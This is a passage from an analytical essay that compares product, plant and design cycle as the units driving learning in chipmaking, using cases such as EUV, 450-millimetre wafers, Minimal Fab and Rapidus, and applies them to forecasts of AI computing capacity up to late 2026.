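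Shared wafers made it cheap to try a design. Each wafer carries chips from many customers, who split the cost of the masks and processing. In autumn 1979 Conway collected 124 designs from 11 universities, had them made and returned the chips 29 days later. If the production run cost a hypothetical $100,000, each design's share would have been about $800.

From 1981 a service called MOSIS offered this regularly, with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. MOSIS owned no fab and bought spare capacity from companies that did. DARPA wanted faster progress in chips and less dependence on a few large suppliers.

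TSMC turned the same idea into a business in 1987. Its founder, Morris Chang, had seen engineers who wanted to start their own companies but could not raise the money for a fab. A foundry let them rent a small part of a plant, even though the plant itself still had to be built as one large investment.

In McNerney and colleagues' terms, a fixed interface reduces the number of things that have to change together. A designer who follows the interface's rules can alter a circuit without asking the foundry to alter its process, and the foundry can raise its yields without asking the designer to redraw the chip. Each side can attempt improvements at its own speed, which is why companies can release new accelerators every year on nodes that change every three years.

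Splitting a chip into several dies extends this to the product itself. Meta's MTIA 300 has its network connections on separate dies inside the package (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026, *MTIA 300*). If the connections between dies stay the same, a company can in principle redesign the computing die and keep the network die. It can also make each die on the node that suits it best. The dies still can't be designed entirely independently, because they share the package's power supply and cooling.

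Separating chip design from production also has drawbacks. Kuan and West cite a review of 142 studies which found that dividing work between separate organisations is most common and efficient where technology changes slowly. They also cite research in which companies that kept design and production together introduced some complex innovations sooner than specialised entrants did. When a new transistor requires changes to both the manufacturing process and the circuits, engineers who know only one of them may miss the best combination.

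The early rules also no longer let designers move a chip to a new node by shortening the unit of measurement, because wires, transistors and memory cells now shrink by different amounts. Moving a chip from N3 to N2 means redoing much of the design work. The interface still lets designers work without owning a fab, but it no longer makes each new node cheap to use.

### The rising price of another try

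McKinsey estimates the cost of designing a leading-edge chip at three successive nodes:

| Node | Cost of one design | Designs that $1 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanometres | $175 million | 5.7 |
| 7 nanometres | $300 million | 3.3 |
| 5 nanometres | $540 million | 1.9 |

These estimates date from around 2020, when few companies had experience with 5-nanometre designs. A company that reuses circuits from an earlier chip can spend much less. But design costs have clearly risen, which counts against the design-cycle view. If progress depends on repeated design attempts, it should slow when each attempt costs three times as much.

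Large sales volumes can offset this. A design that costs $540 million adds $540 to the cost of each chip if the company sells a million, but $54 if it sells ten million. One such design would cost less than half a per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, which was $115.8 billion. A start-up might spend all its money on a single chip. Volume therefore has another indirect role, because it affects how many design cycles a company can afford.

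The research behind each new node has also grown more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the pace of Moore's law with the number of researchers working to sustain it. Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They interpreted this as a steep fall in research productivity and found similar falls in other industries.

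Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, objects to the standard of comparison. After about 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The commentary argues that there is no reason to expect the next doubling, to 64 million times the original density, to take only as much work as the first. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it doesn't affect the finding that another process cycle requires far more research than it once did.

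By the same figures, a simple count of research effort fits the trial-and-error model poorly. Even if γ × d* were 1, which corresponds to a 50% learning rate, 25 halvings of transistor area would require 25 doublings of attempts, or about 33 million times as many. With 18 times as many researchers, each would have to make nearly two million times as many attempts as a researcher in the early 1970s. At the more usual value of 3, attempts would have to double 75 times, which is impossible.

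The first of these figures is not absurd, because computers have greatly increased the number of designs one engineer can test. Still, it is more plausible that researchers repeatedly started new searches, by inventing new light sources, materials and transistor shapes, than that they continued a single search for five decades. If so, the growing number of researchers reflects the work needed to find each new starting point. The design cycle would then be a poor unit for forecasting unless the forecaster also knew how much work went into each cycle.

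### What AI design tools have changed

AI tools can increase the number of attempts that fit into one chip cycle. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system based on reinforcement learning, which improves through trial and reward, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that often took engineers months. Google has used the method in several generations of its AI processors.

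Researchers still dispute how much better the method is than older software. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that established optimisation methods often matched or beat it in their tests. Google's researchers replied that the tests had skipped the system's prior training and used too little computing power. Google has used the layouts in finished chips, which shows that they work but not that other tools would have done worse.

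AI has also changed circuits directly. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google's engineers checked that the simplified circuit gave the same results and included it in the design for a forthcoming AI processor. In the model's terms, this was a successful attempt to improve one component.

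Design is only part of the cycle, however. A wafer still takes months to pass through the fab, and Meta expects its MTIA 450 to reach data centres four to ten months after the first samples arrived. Suppose a chip takes 24 months from the start of design to installation, with 14 months for design, four for manufacture and six for testing and tuning. Tools that halved the design time would shorten the cycle by seven months, or 29%. In the model with γ × d* at 3, a company that kept its original schedule and made more attempts instead would need eight times as many to halve the cost that design can influence.

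## Cases in which the three units point different ways

Chip output, fab costs and the number of process nodes mostly rose together, so the long record of falling prices fits all three views. The views predict different outcomes in a few episodes. In each case below, the product is whatever the company sells, which is a machine for a toolmaker and a chip or wafer for a chipmaker. Fixing this definition in advance keeps us from changing the product view's unit to suit the result.

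### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The finest line that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the rest of the process. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines, and the next version, High-NA, has a larger numerical aperture.

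| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Wavelength ÷ aperture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced before EUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 25 nm |

At the same k, EUV prints lines about 3.5 times narrower than the older scanners. Chipmakers can also make fine patterns with the older scanners' longer wavelength by exposing a layer several times, but Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* notes that this blurs the edges.

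The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of commercial EUV scanners. Each machine creates its light by firing lasers at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. An early model weighed 180 tons, had more than 100,000 components and cost $120 million, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*.

If the product is the unit that drives learning, ASML's scanners should improve slowly, because each is enormous and the company builds few of them. If it is the plant, most improvement should come from large fabs that run many scanners side by side. If it is the design cycle, gains should come with new models, and slowly if each model takes years.

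EUV lithography developed slowly. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s (Hofman, *Making EUV*, 2022). In *Extreme ultraviolet lithography's path to manufacturing* (2009), Levinson expected volume use "as early as 2013", once engineers had improved the light source and dealt with defects in the masks. Chipmakers began high-volume production with EUV in 2019 (Yen, *EUV lithography*), six years after the earliest date Levinson gave.

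ASML still sells few EUV machines. It sold 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. The newsletter chippub puts ASML's EUV sales that year at €11.6 billion, or 48% of system revenue. If the average EUV machine sold for €200 million to €250 million, ASML sold 46 to 58 of them.

EUV scanners have improved since 2019, but buyers have not received all of the benefit. ASML told investors that its newest standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160, and that the price rose in proportion (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*). A fab therefore gets 38% more output from each scanner, but the machine cost per wafer has barely changed. ASML plans to reach about 330 wafers an hour by 2030 by raising the light source's power from 600 to 1,000 watts, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%*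 (2026).

The delay and rising price of EUV scanners fit the product view, and the jump in speed from one model to the next fits the design-cycle view. Physics explains the delay at least as well as size does, because engineers had to invent a bright, reliable source of extreme ultraviolet light, which air absorbs. No small EUV scanner existed for comparison, so we cannot tell whether a smaller machine would have arrived sooner. A lumpy product can still keep a granular one improving, since chipmakers used these few machines to go on shrinking transistors.

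High-NA is a harder case for the design-cycle view. The machines became available in 2024, but they cost about $400 million each, double the previous generation, according to AI News. If a High-NA scanner prints the same number of wafers an hour as the older machines, it saves money only when one of its exposures replaces more than two ordinary ones. Savings on etching and other steps between exposures lower that threshold somewhat.

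In April 2026, a TSMC executive said the company had no plans to buy High-NA machines because they were too expensive (TechNode, 2026). In September, TSMC committed to using them in volume production from 2030 (TSMC, 2026). C.C. Wei told analysts in October that by then the technology would be mature and its cost suitable for volume production, according to 张.

Other chipmakers have chosen different dates. Intel has started small-scale production with High-NA and plans to use it for its 14A node in 2028 (van Gerven, *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, 2026). Samsung had hoped to introduce High-NA at its 2-nanometre and 1.4-nanometre nodes but now aims for a 1-nanometre node around 2030, because the technology still needs improvement (TrendForce, *Samsung Reportedly Eyes High-NA EUV for 1nm around 2030*, 2026).

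ASML and TSMC also want to replace today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones. With the current masks, a High-NA scanner prints only half the usual area at once, so chipmakers have to stitch two exposures together to make the largest dies. The companies aim to have a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and use them in production by 2033.

TSMC plans three more nodes, A14, A13 and A12, without the newest scanners. This gives some support to the plant view, because engineers are developing new nodes with a type of machine they already know well. But the small density gains expected from A14 and A13 suggest that this approach may be nearing its limits.

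### The 450-millimetre wafer

Chipmakers had moved to larger wafers many times before they considered going from 300 to 450 millimetres. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area. Many machines treat a whole wafer at once, so each chip gets cheaper if processing the larger wafer costs less than 2.25 times as much. Lithography benefits less, because a scanner prints a wafer patch by patch.

Suppose lithography is a quarter of a wafer's cost, and moving to a larger wafer raises lithography costs 2.25-fold and all other costs 1.4-fold. The larger wafer then costs 0.25 × 2.25 + 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.61 times as much, and each chip costs 28% less. If lithography is half of the cost, the saving per chip falls to 19%. These shares are illustrative, but they show why expensive scanners weakened the case for larger wafers.

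On the plant view, the move is worthwhile because it brings economies of scale. It makes almost no difference on the product view, since the dies stay the same size and customers need the same number of them. On the design-cycle view, it could do harm by taking engineers away from the next node.

Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to work towards 450-millimetre wafers, and the industry's roadmap scheduled the change for 2012. By the end of 2013, a consortium in New York State had 41 machines for the larger wafers, at its own site or with partners and suppliers, and expected volume production in 2018 or 2019 (McLellan 2014, *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip*). Intel pulled back in 2014, and the consortium wound down at the end of 2016 after its members decided that the timing was wrong (McGrath 2017, *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*). Modern fabs still use 300-millimetre wafers.

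The main dispute was over who would pay. *450mm Wafers* (Castellano, 2010) reports that Intel had championed the 150-millimetre wafer and IBM the 200-millimetre one, but equipment makers took on the 300-millimetre wafer. According to DV Hardware (2017), the equipment makers remembered how demand for their machines had fallen after the change to 300 millimetres.

Toolmakers had good reason to worry about the move to 450-millimetre wafers. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so if new machines process as many wafers an hour as the old ones, a fab needs 56% fewer machines to make the same number of chips. To keep its revenue, a toolmaker would have to charge 2.25 times as much for each machine, and the chipmaker would then save nothing on equipment. Much of the saving that chipmakers expected would therefore have come from their suppliers' income, and the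 suppliers also had to pay for new designs.

Another reason TSMC refused was that the project would have tied up too many of its researchers, according to an oral history by its head of research and development, Shang-Yi Chiang, quoted by SemiWiki. Intel, with its larger research budget, would have suffered less. Chiang saw larger wafers as a way for "a big guy" to "squeeze the small guy out" and advised TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, against them in 2013. TSMC announced that it would concentrate on advanced technology instead. According to Chiang, when Intel's manufacturing chief proposed that all the companies share the costs, Samsung's representatives did not respond.

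Intel's reported reasons were instead that its existing fabs had spare capacity and that it already had an empty building for another one. A larger wafer is profitable only if customers want the extra chips.

TSMC decided that its engineers' time was worth more on new processes than on larger wafers, which supports the design-cycle view. TSMC later overtook Intel in manufacturing technology, but this decision cannot explain why, because Intel had also dropped the larger wafer.

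Transistor costs stopped falling at around the time the larger wafer was due, which supporters of the plant view could cite in their favor. But the larger wafer might have postponed the slowdown by only a year or two, since its single saving of 28% is about half of what an old node delivered when it cut costs by 50%. The companies stopped before anyone ran a fab for the larger wafer in volume, so the outcome is weak evidence on whether larger plants make chips cheaper.

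### Fabs with half-inch wafers

Japan's Minimal Fab shrinks the plant instead. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes machines about 29 centimetres wide and 1.4 metres tall that process wafers half an inch across. The system needs no clean room, and its designers aimed for a thousandth of the investment of a conventional fab.

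If the plant is the unit that drives learning and small units improve faster, cheap fabs like Minimal Fab should improve quickly as companies build many of them. If chips are cheap because fabs are large, Minimal Fab should stay limited to small orders. If the design cycle is the unit, Minimal Fab should have an advantage in developing new chips, because a laboratory with its own fab can test ideas without waiting for a foundry. If the product is the unit, Minimal Fab should have no special advantage, since conventional fabs already make small chips in far greater numbers.

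The project has produced working circuits. Its developers made all the basic transistor types in 2015 and a packaged device in 2016, according to Nanoindustry. In 2019 Japan's space agency and a national research institute used the project's production system to make prototype circuits, as a step towards chips for spacecraft (JAXA, *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System*, 2019).

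The minimal fab's commercial role has stayed small. Its developers predicted that half-inch and 12-inch wafers would eventually share the market about equally, but nothing close to that has happened. Yokogawa offers the system for prototypes, small production runs and training (*Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*). According to Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*, the Japanese government revived it in 2024 to train engineers.

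For volume production, a Minimal Fab compares poorly with a large fab on plant cost. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million for a Minimal Fab, against up to $10 billion for a TSMC fab that processes more than 100,000 wafers a month. A 300-millimetre wafer has about 576 times the area of the half-inch wafer used in a Minimal Fab. To match the large fab's plant cost per unit of area, a Minimal Fab at the starting price would have to finish about 33,000 wafers a month, or one every 78 seconds around the clock.

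Minimal Fab's half-inch wafers are also too small for the chips that matter most for AI. Each wafer has an area of about 123 square millimetres, while many AI processors use dies of around 800. Minimal Fab therefore provides no evidence on whether small plants would make these chips better or worse.

The result fits the plant view that large fabs make cheap chips, and it counts against the hope that a small plant improves faster just because it is small. Low demand explains the result equally well. Few customers need a hundred simple chips at short notice, so developers have had little chance to build enough small fabs to test the theory.

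Start-ups are pursuing the idea too. Shiro Hara, who led the work on Minimal Fab, is also affiliated with Hundred Semiconductors, a company that helped develop a tool for depositing thin films. *Formation of Ferroelectric HfNx Films Using Minimal Fab Reactive Sputtering Tool* (Noda, Yabuta and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. At the same conference, Noda, Hara and others presented an analysis of why results vary across a single Minimal Fab wafer. In the United States, the engineers Sam Zeloof and Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi to build small, fast fabs, but that goal should not count as evidence until such fabs have a production record.

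### Smaller batches and shorter queues

A company can also leave the fab at full size and shorten the time wafers spend inside it. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School and seven co-authors argued for this in a 2008 article, *The New Economics of Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Fab managers let wafers pile up in front of every expensive machine to try to keep it busy. The blog Isegoria quotes the article's description of a storage tower holding $10 million to $100 million worth of waiting wafers.

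Two standard results about queues explain the cost of this habit. The first links the number of wafers in a fab to the time each one spends there:

time in the fab = wafers in the fab ÷ wafers finished per day

A fab that holds 60,000 wafers and finishes 1,000 a day takes 60 days to make one. If it holds 20,000 and still finishes 1,000 a day, it takes 20 days. The second result, for a simple queue with random arrivals, gives the average wait at one machine:

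average wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the machine is busy. The wait grows steeply as u nears 100%, from four times a wafer's processing time at 80% to 19 times at 95%.

Consultants among Christensen's co-authors applied Toyota's production methods to a working fab in early 2007. In seven months, the cost per wafer fell by 12% and the time in the fab by 67%, without new equipment or changes to the chip designs. Cutting the time by that much lets engineers run three experiments in a row in the time that one used to take.

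If design cycles drive learning, the quicker feedback should speed it up. If the product is the unit that matters, there should be no gain beyond what extra output brings, and if it is the plant, experience at one site should bring steady improvement. At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative output must rise by 49% to cut costs by 12%. A fab with steady output could reach that increase in seven months only if it had been running for little more than a year beforehand.

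The case is modest evidence for faster feedback. The consultants were reporting on their own unnamed client and had no similar fab for comparison. Better management and less idle stock could also have produced the saving without anyone learning more about the process.

*The Future of the Microprocessor Business*, by Bass and Christensen, predicted that companies built to make customised chips quickly would overtake some of those devoted to Moore's law. Custom chips, such as Google's and Meta's accelerators, have become common. But TSMC makes most of them in enormous fabs while still pursuing smaller transistors, so the industry now makes a wider variety of chips and still relies on large plants.

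Rapidus, a Japanese foundry founded in 2022, has built much of its strategy on fast feedback. In many fabs, some machines process a batch of wafers together. Rapidus processes each wafer separately in every step that forms the transistors, so its engineers can collect data on each wafer and adjust the settings for the next. This requires more expensive equipment and lowers the output of some machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

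Rapidus promises to finish a wafer in 50 days instead of the usual 120, and urgent orders in 15, as van Gerven reports in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). At 50 days, engineers could complete seven successive rounds of experiments a year instead of three, so the design-cycle view predicts that yields will rise unusually fast. The plant view predicts trouble because Rapidus has one new fab and no production history. The product view predicts slow learning until Rapidus makes chips in volume.

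Rapidus made working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, but progress has been difficult since then. Every advanced processor needs hundreds of millions of cells of SRAM, a fast memory built into the chip. Even if only one cell in a million failed, a chip with 300 million cells would have 300 bad ones, so making a few good transistors is little evidence that a company can make a whole working chip.

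*日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (Eastmoney, November 2026) cited unnamed insiders who said Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM, was at least months behind schedule and had particle problems in its clean room. A company spokesperson said that Rapidus was still aiming for mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, and that a panel of outside experts had reported progress in September.

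*Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December report by Nikkei Asia that full-scale production of Rapidus's high-end AI chips would be delayed to fiscal 2028 or later. Simpler chips are still due in fiscal 2027. Rapidus blamed the delay on growing customer demands, which slowed work on the design kit for AI chips.

TSMC, by contrast, already makes test memory at high yields on A14, a later node. This comparison is evidence for the importance of accumulated experience and agrees with Cabral and Leiblein's finding that companies adopt a new process more readily if they have made the previous generation. More than 150 Rapidus engineers trained with IBM in New York State, but this training does not replace years of volume production.

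Rapidus's troubles do not refute the case for fast feedback, because nobody can tell whether Rapidus would be further behind without single-wafer processing, or how a company with TSMC's experience would perform with it.

By July 2026, Rapidus had no volume orders and had not published a yield, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Reaching stable 2-nanometre production will cost roughly ¥5 trillion, or about $32 billion. Processing wafers one at a time makes the batch small, but the plant is still a large, indivisible investment.

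### The cases side by side

A handful of cases from one industry cannot settle a general theory of size and learning. Two are unfinished, and in none did a company change one unit while everything else stayed the same. The last column of the table therefore matters as much as the one before it.

| Case | Result by December 2026 | Still a plan or promise | View that gains | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
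| EUV | Volume use in 2019, not 2013; speed up from 160 to 220 wafers an hour | 330 wafers an hour by 2030 | Product for the delay, design cycle for the gains | Physics of the light source |
| High-NA | Machines available since 2024; small-scale production at Intel | Volume use at Intel in 2028 and TSMC in 2030 | Plant, slightly | Price |
| 450 mm wafers | Abandoned before volume production | None | Design cycle, slightly | Dispute over who would pay; spare capacity |
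| Minimal Fab | Prototypes, small runs and training | An equal share of the market | Plant | Low demand; wafer too small for AI dies |
| Shorter queues, 2007 | Cost per wafer down 12%, time down 67% in one fab | Wider gains across the industry | Design cycle, slightly | Better management |
| Rapidus | Working transistors; reported SRAM problems | 50-day production; AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later | Plant, for now | Newcomer's inexperience; no volume customer |

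## What the choice of unit changes in AI hardware forecasts

Forecasters often describe AI hardware with a single growth rate, although buyers, governments and AI companies care about three quantities: price-performance (computing speed per dollar), the total computing power of all the AI chips made in a year, and how soon output rises when customers suddenly want more.

Price-performance and total computing power can move in opposite directions. If orders for AI accelerators double next month while every suitable fab is full, output barely changes at first, so sellers raise prices and price-performance gets worse. Total computing power still grows that year because newer designs replace older ones on the same production lines.

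The table shows which unit seems to govern each quantity. This is an inference from how the industry has behaved, and no study has tested it directly.

| Quantity | Unit that matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Design cycle | New nodes and new chip designs brought most of the past gains |
| Computing power made per year | Plant and design cycle together | Plants limit the number of wafers, and designs determine how much computing each wafer provides |
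| Response to a jump in demand | Plant | A full fab cannot start more wafers, and a new one takes years |

The number of products made has a smaller direct role, through higher yields and the money that sales bring in for the next design.

### Four factors behind the growth in computing power

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. This total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin processors by the end of July, so a lull between generations could explain the apparent slowdown.

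An identity breaks this growth into its sources:

computing power added per year = leading-edge wafers × share of them used for AI × good chips per wafer × performance per chip

The growth factors multiply in the same way. If the number of wafers grows by 10%, performance per chip grows by 50%, and nothing else changes, computing power grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65.

In June 2025, SEMI (2025), the industry association for chipmakers and their suppliers, forecast the first factor. It expected fabs' capacity at 7 nanometres and below to grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028, an average of about 14% a year. If wafers grow 1.14-fold a year and computing power grows 2.5-fold, the other three factors must together supply 2.5 ÷ 1.14 = 2.19-fold growth a year.

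SEMI made this forecast before TSMC raised its capital budget to a record, so it may be too low. The result also depends on which wafers count as leading-edge. TSMC's N3 capacity, for example, should grow from about 125,000 wafers a month to 180,000 during 2026.

| Assumed growth in wafers | Basis | Growth needed from the other factors |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | SEMI's average for 2024–2028 | 2.19-fold |
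| 18% | SEMI's forecast for 2026 alone | 2.12-fold |
| 44% | TSMC's N3 capacity in 2026 | 1.74-fold |

The last row overstates the growth in total advanced capacity, because TSMC is making some N3 wafers on equipment that used to make N5 wafers. Most of the growth would still have to come from the other factors.

Forecasting good chips per wafer and performance per chip separately is risky because raising one can lower the other. A processor with four large dies can be about twice as fast as one with two, but it uses twice as much silicon, so the fab gets no more computing power from each wafer. Forecasting performance per wafer, the product of the two factors, accounts for this tradeoff.

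Shipments of Google's TPU accelerators illustrate the problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies many of them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65 = 1.21), and on a logarithmic scale the increase in the number of chips accounts for 72% of the growth in computing power. These figures cover only one quarter's growth, and performance per wafer rose by less than 21% if the newer chips use more silicon.

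A new process node adds fairly little to performance per wafer. A14 is close to 20% denser than N2 and, according to Nenni (2026) in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, should run 10–15% faster at the same power. A wafer of A14 chips could then do 32–38% more computing than a wafer of N2 chips, if buyers accept that its chips together draw about 20% more electricity. Over the roughly three years between the nodes, this is a gain of 10–11% a year, so larger gains have to come from chip design.

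The size of those gains depends on what kind of computing the forecaster measures. Epoch AI estimates that in one year the world's capacity for calculations with 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI, grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. A forecast of how many agents the world can run will therefore be far too low if it uses the 8-bit growth rate.

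### Why the AI share cannot keep rising

Increasing the share of leading-edge wafers used for AI can add a lot to growth for a few years, but the share cannot exceed 100%. It will stop rising before then because phones, laptops and ordinary servers need advanced chips too. Suppose the limit is 90% and the share grows 1.5-fold a year.

| AI share today | Years until it reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 |
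| 40% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.0 |

TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of how much room is left. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张, while smartphones brought in 21%. If high-performance computing took over all of TSMC's revenue and the total stayed the same, it would grow only 1.47-fold. The AI share of wafers is probably lower than 68%, because the category also includes ordinary processors and network chips, and because AI chips may bring in more revenue per wafer than other products.

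In this example, the AI share grows 1.5-fold a year and wafers 1.14-fold, so performance per wafer must grow 1.46-fold for computing power to grow 2.5-fold. Once the share stops rising, growth drops to 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67-fold a year, and computing power doubles about every 16 months instead of every nine.

Growth can return to its earlier pace only if companies build fabs faster or get more computing out of each wafer. With wafer output growing 14% a year and new process nodes adding 10% a year, chip designers would have to double the performance of each wafer every year to keep total growth at 2.5-fold a year. Nvidia and its rivals release accelerators about once a year, but part of each release's gain comes from using more silicon, which does not raise performance per wafer.

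Spending also limits how fast computing power can grow. The computing power that buyers can afford equals their spending times price-performance. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, an assumption for illustration, computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year only if spending grows 1.79-fold. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and three years of 1.79-fold growth would bring it to about $5.7 trillion. Better designs would help here too, by reducing the spending needed for the same computing power.

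Individual AI companies can grow faster than the whole industry by taking a larger share of the chips. According to *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because companies built larger supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI developers probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they can keep increasing their share for some time. But that share also has a limit, and forecasters should not apply one company's growth rate to the whole industry.

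### When wafers are not the bottleneck

An accelerator also needs advanced packaging and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor. The number of finished accelerators is the smallest of three quantities:

- good dies ÷ dies per package
- packaging capacity
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per package

Suppose fabs make enough dies for ten million accelerators, memory makers supply enough stacks for nine million, and packaging plants can assemble eight million. The industry then makes eight million. Another fab would add nothing, while 10% more packaging capacity would add 800,000 accelerators.

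Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, not the supply of processor dies, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. A forecast based only on wafer capacity would have been too high for that year. It could also have been too low for the next year, because chip output can grow faster than wafer capacity while packaging and memory catch up.

### How quickly plants can respond

Output of AI computing power rose about sixfold in 2023, although a new fab takes years to build. Epoch AI links the surge to demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's H100. Companies did not need a new generation of fabs, because AI chips used a small part of existing advanced capacity. Foundries could give more of their wafers to AI customers, and each wafer carried a better design.

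The same response will be weaker next time if AI already uses a large share of the wafers. If AI uses 10% of a foundry's wafers, the foundry can increase its AI output fivefold by moving another 40% of its wafers to AI. If AI already uses 60%, moving all the rest would increase AI output by only two thirds.

After that, companies have to add capacity. 张 reports these dates from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call:

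| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

The Arizona fab shows that constructing the building takes only part of the time before production starts. TSMC had finished construction by April 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, but volume production will start at least 14 months after that. In October the company was still moving in and installing equipment.

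TSMC announced the additional fab in Tainan in October 2026, 14 to 20 months before it is due to start production. That is less than the two to three years C.C. Wei gives for building a fab. TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement, and it already has a working N3 process and experienced staff in neighbouring fabs. Even with these advantages, the time from announcement to production is more than a year.

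Accounts of the October call disagree on how many plants TSMC is building. 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) gives nearly 20, and 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gives nearly 25. 张's summary also gives nearly 25 projects, but in the Chinese transcript below it, Wei says nearly 20. Wei then listed 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, 18 or 19 in total, so the lower figure is more likely right. Neither figure translates directly into wafer output, because some of the plants will do packaging.

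TSMC also expects to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027. N2 brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so doubling N2 capacity would not by itself double total output.

Plants also respond slowly because their owners worry about building too many. A fab that TSMC approves today will depend on demand in 2029 and beyond. If that demand falls short, the fab may sit empty for years, whereas a company that sells a small product from spare capacity can correct a mistake within months. Wei told analysts that before TSMC plans capacity, it sends its own teams to check on the construction and power supply of data centres in the United States.

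### Terafab

Terafab, a joint venture between Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla to make chips for AI and robots, is a test of how fast a well-funded newcomer can add capacity. The companies plan to spend $16.8 billion at first on a site in Grimes County, Texas, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Construction had begun by August, when Jin's *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (2026) reported that the total could reach $119 billion. By late September, builders had poured concrete foundations and were clearing more land, according to Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026).

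In October, Musk said the Terafab venture aimed to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) quotes him calling the schedule "very aggressive" and putting "big error bars" on it.

That would be about two years after construction began. In April, answering a question about Terafab, Wei gave times for building a fab and bringing it up to full production that add up to three to five years. By that rule, Terafab would reach full production between mid-2029 and mid-2031. TSMC has a commercial reason to discourage a rival, and its own plans for Tainan are faster than the rule suggests. But SpaceX and Tesla have never run a leading-edge fab, and Rapidus's troubles show that much can still go wrong after a newcomer has made its first transistors.

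TSMC could supply the missing experience. Wei confirmed in October that the company was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity and was also considering a site of its own in Texas. The talks had not produced an agreement, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared fab.

Terafab's long-term goal is to make one terawatt of computing power a year, measured by the electricity the chips draw. If each large die draws one kilowatt and each wafer provides 40 good dies, a terawatt would take a billion dies, or about 2.1 million wafers a month. SEMI forecasts that the world's advanced capacity will be 1.4 million wafers a month in 2028. Even $119 billion would buy only about six fabs at $20 billion each. If each fab processed 50,000 wafers a month, the six would make a seventh of what the goal requires.

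A forecaster can include Terafab without accepting or dismissing its schedule by weighting its possible output by probability. For example, a 20% chance that it makes 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2029 adds 10,000 wafers a month to the expected total, less than 1% of the capacity SEMI forecasts for 2028. The project would matter much more to a forecast for the 2030s if its first fab worked.

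### How AI could speed up its own hardware

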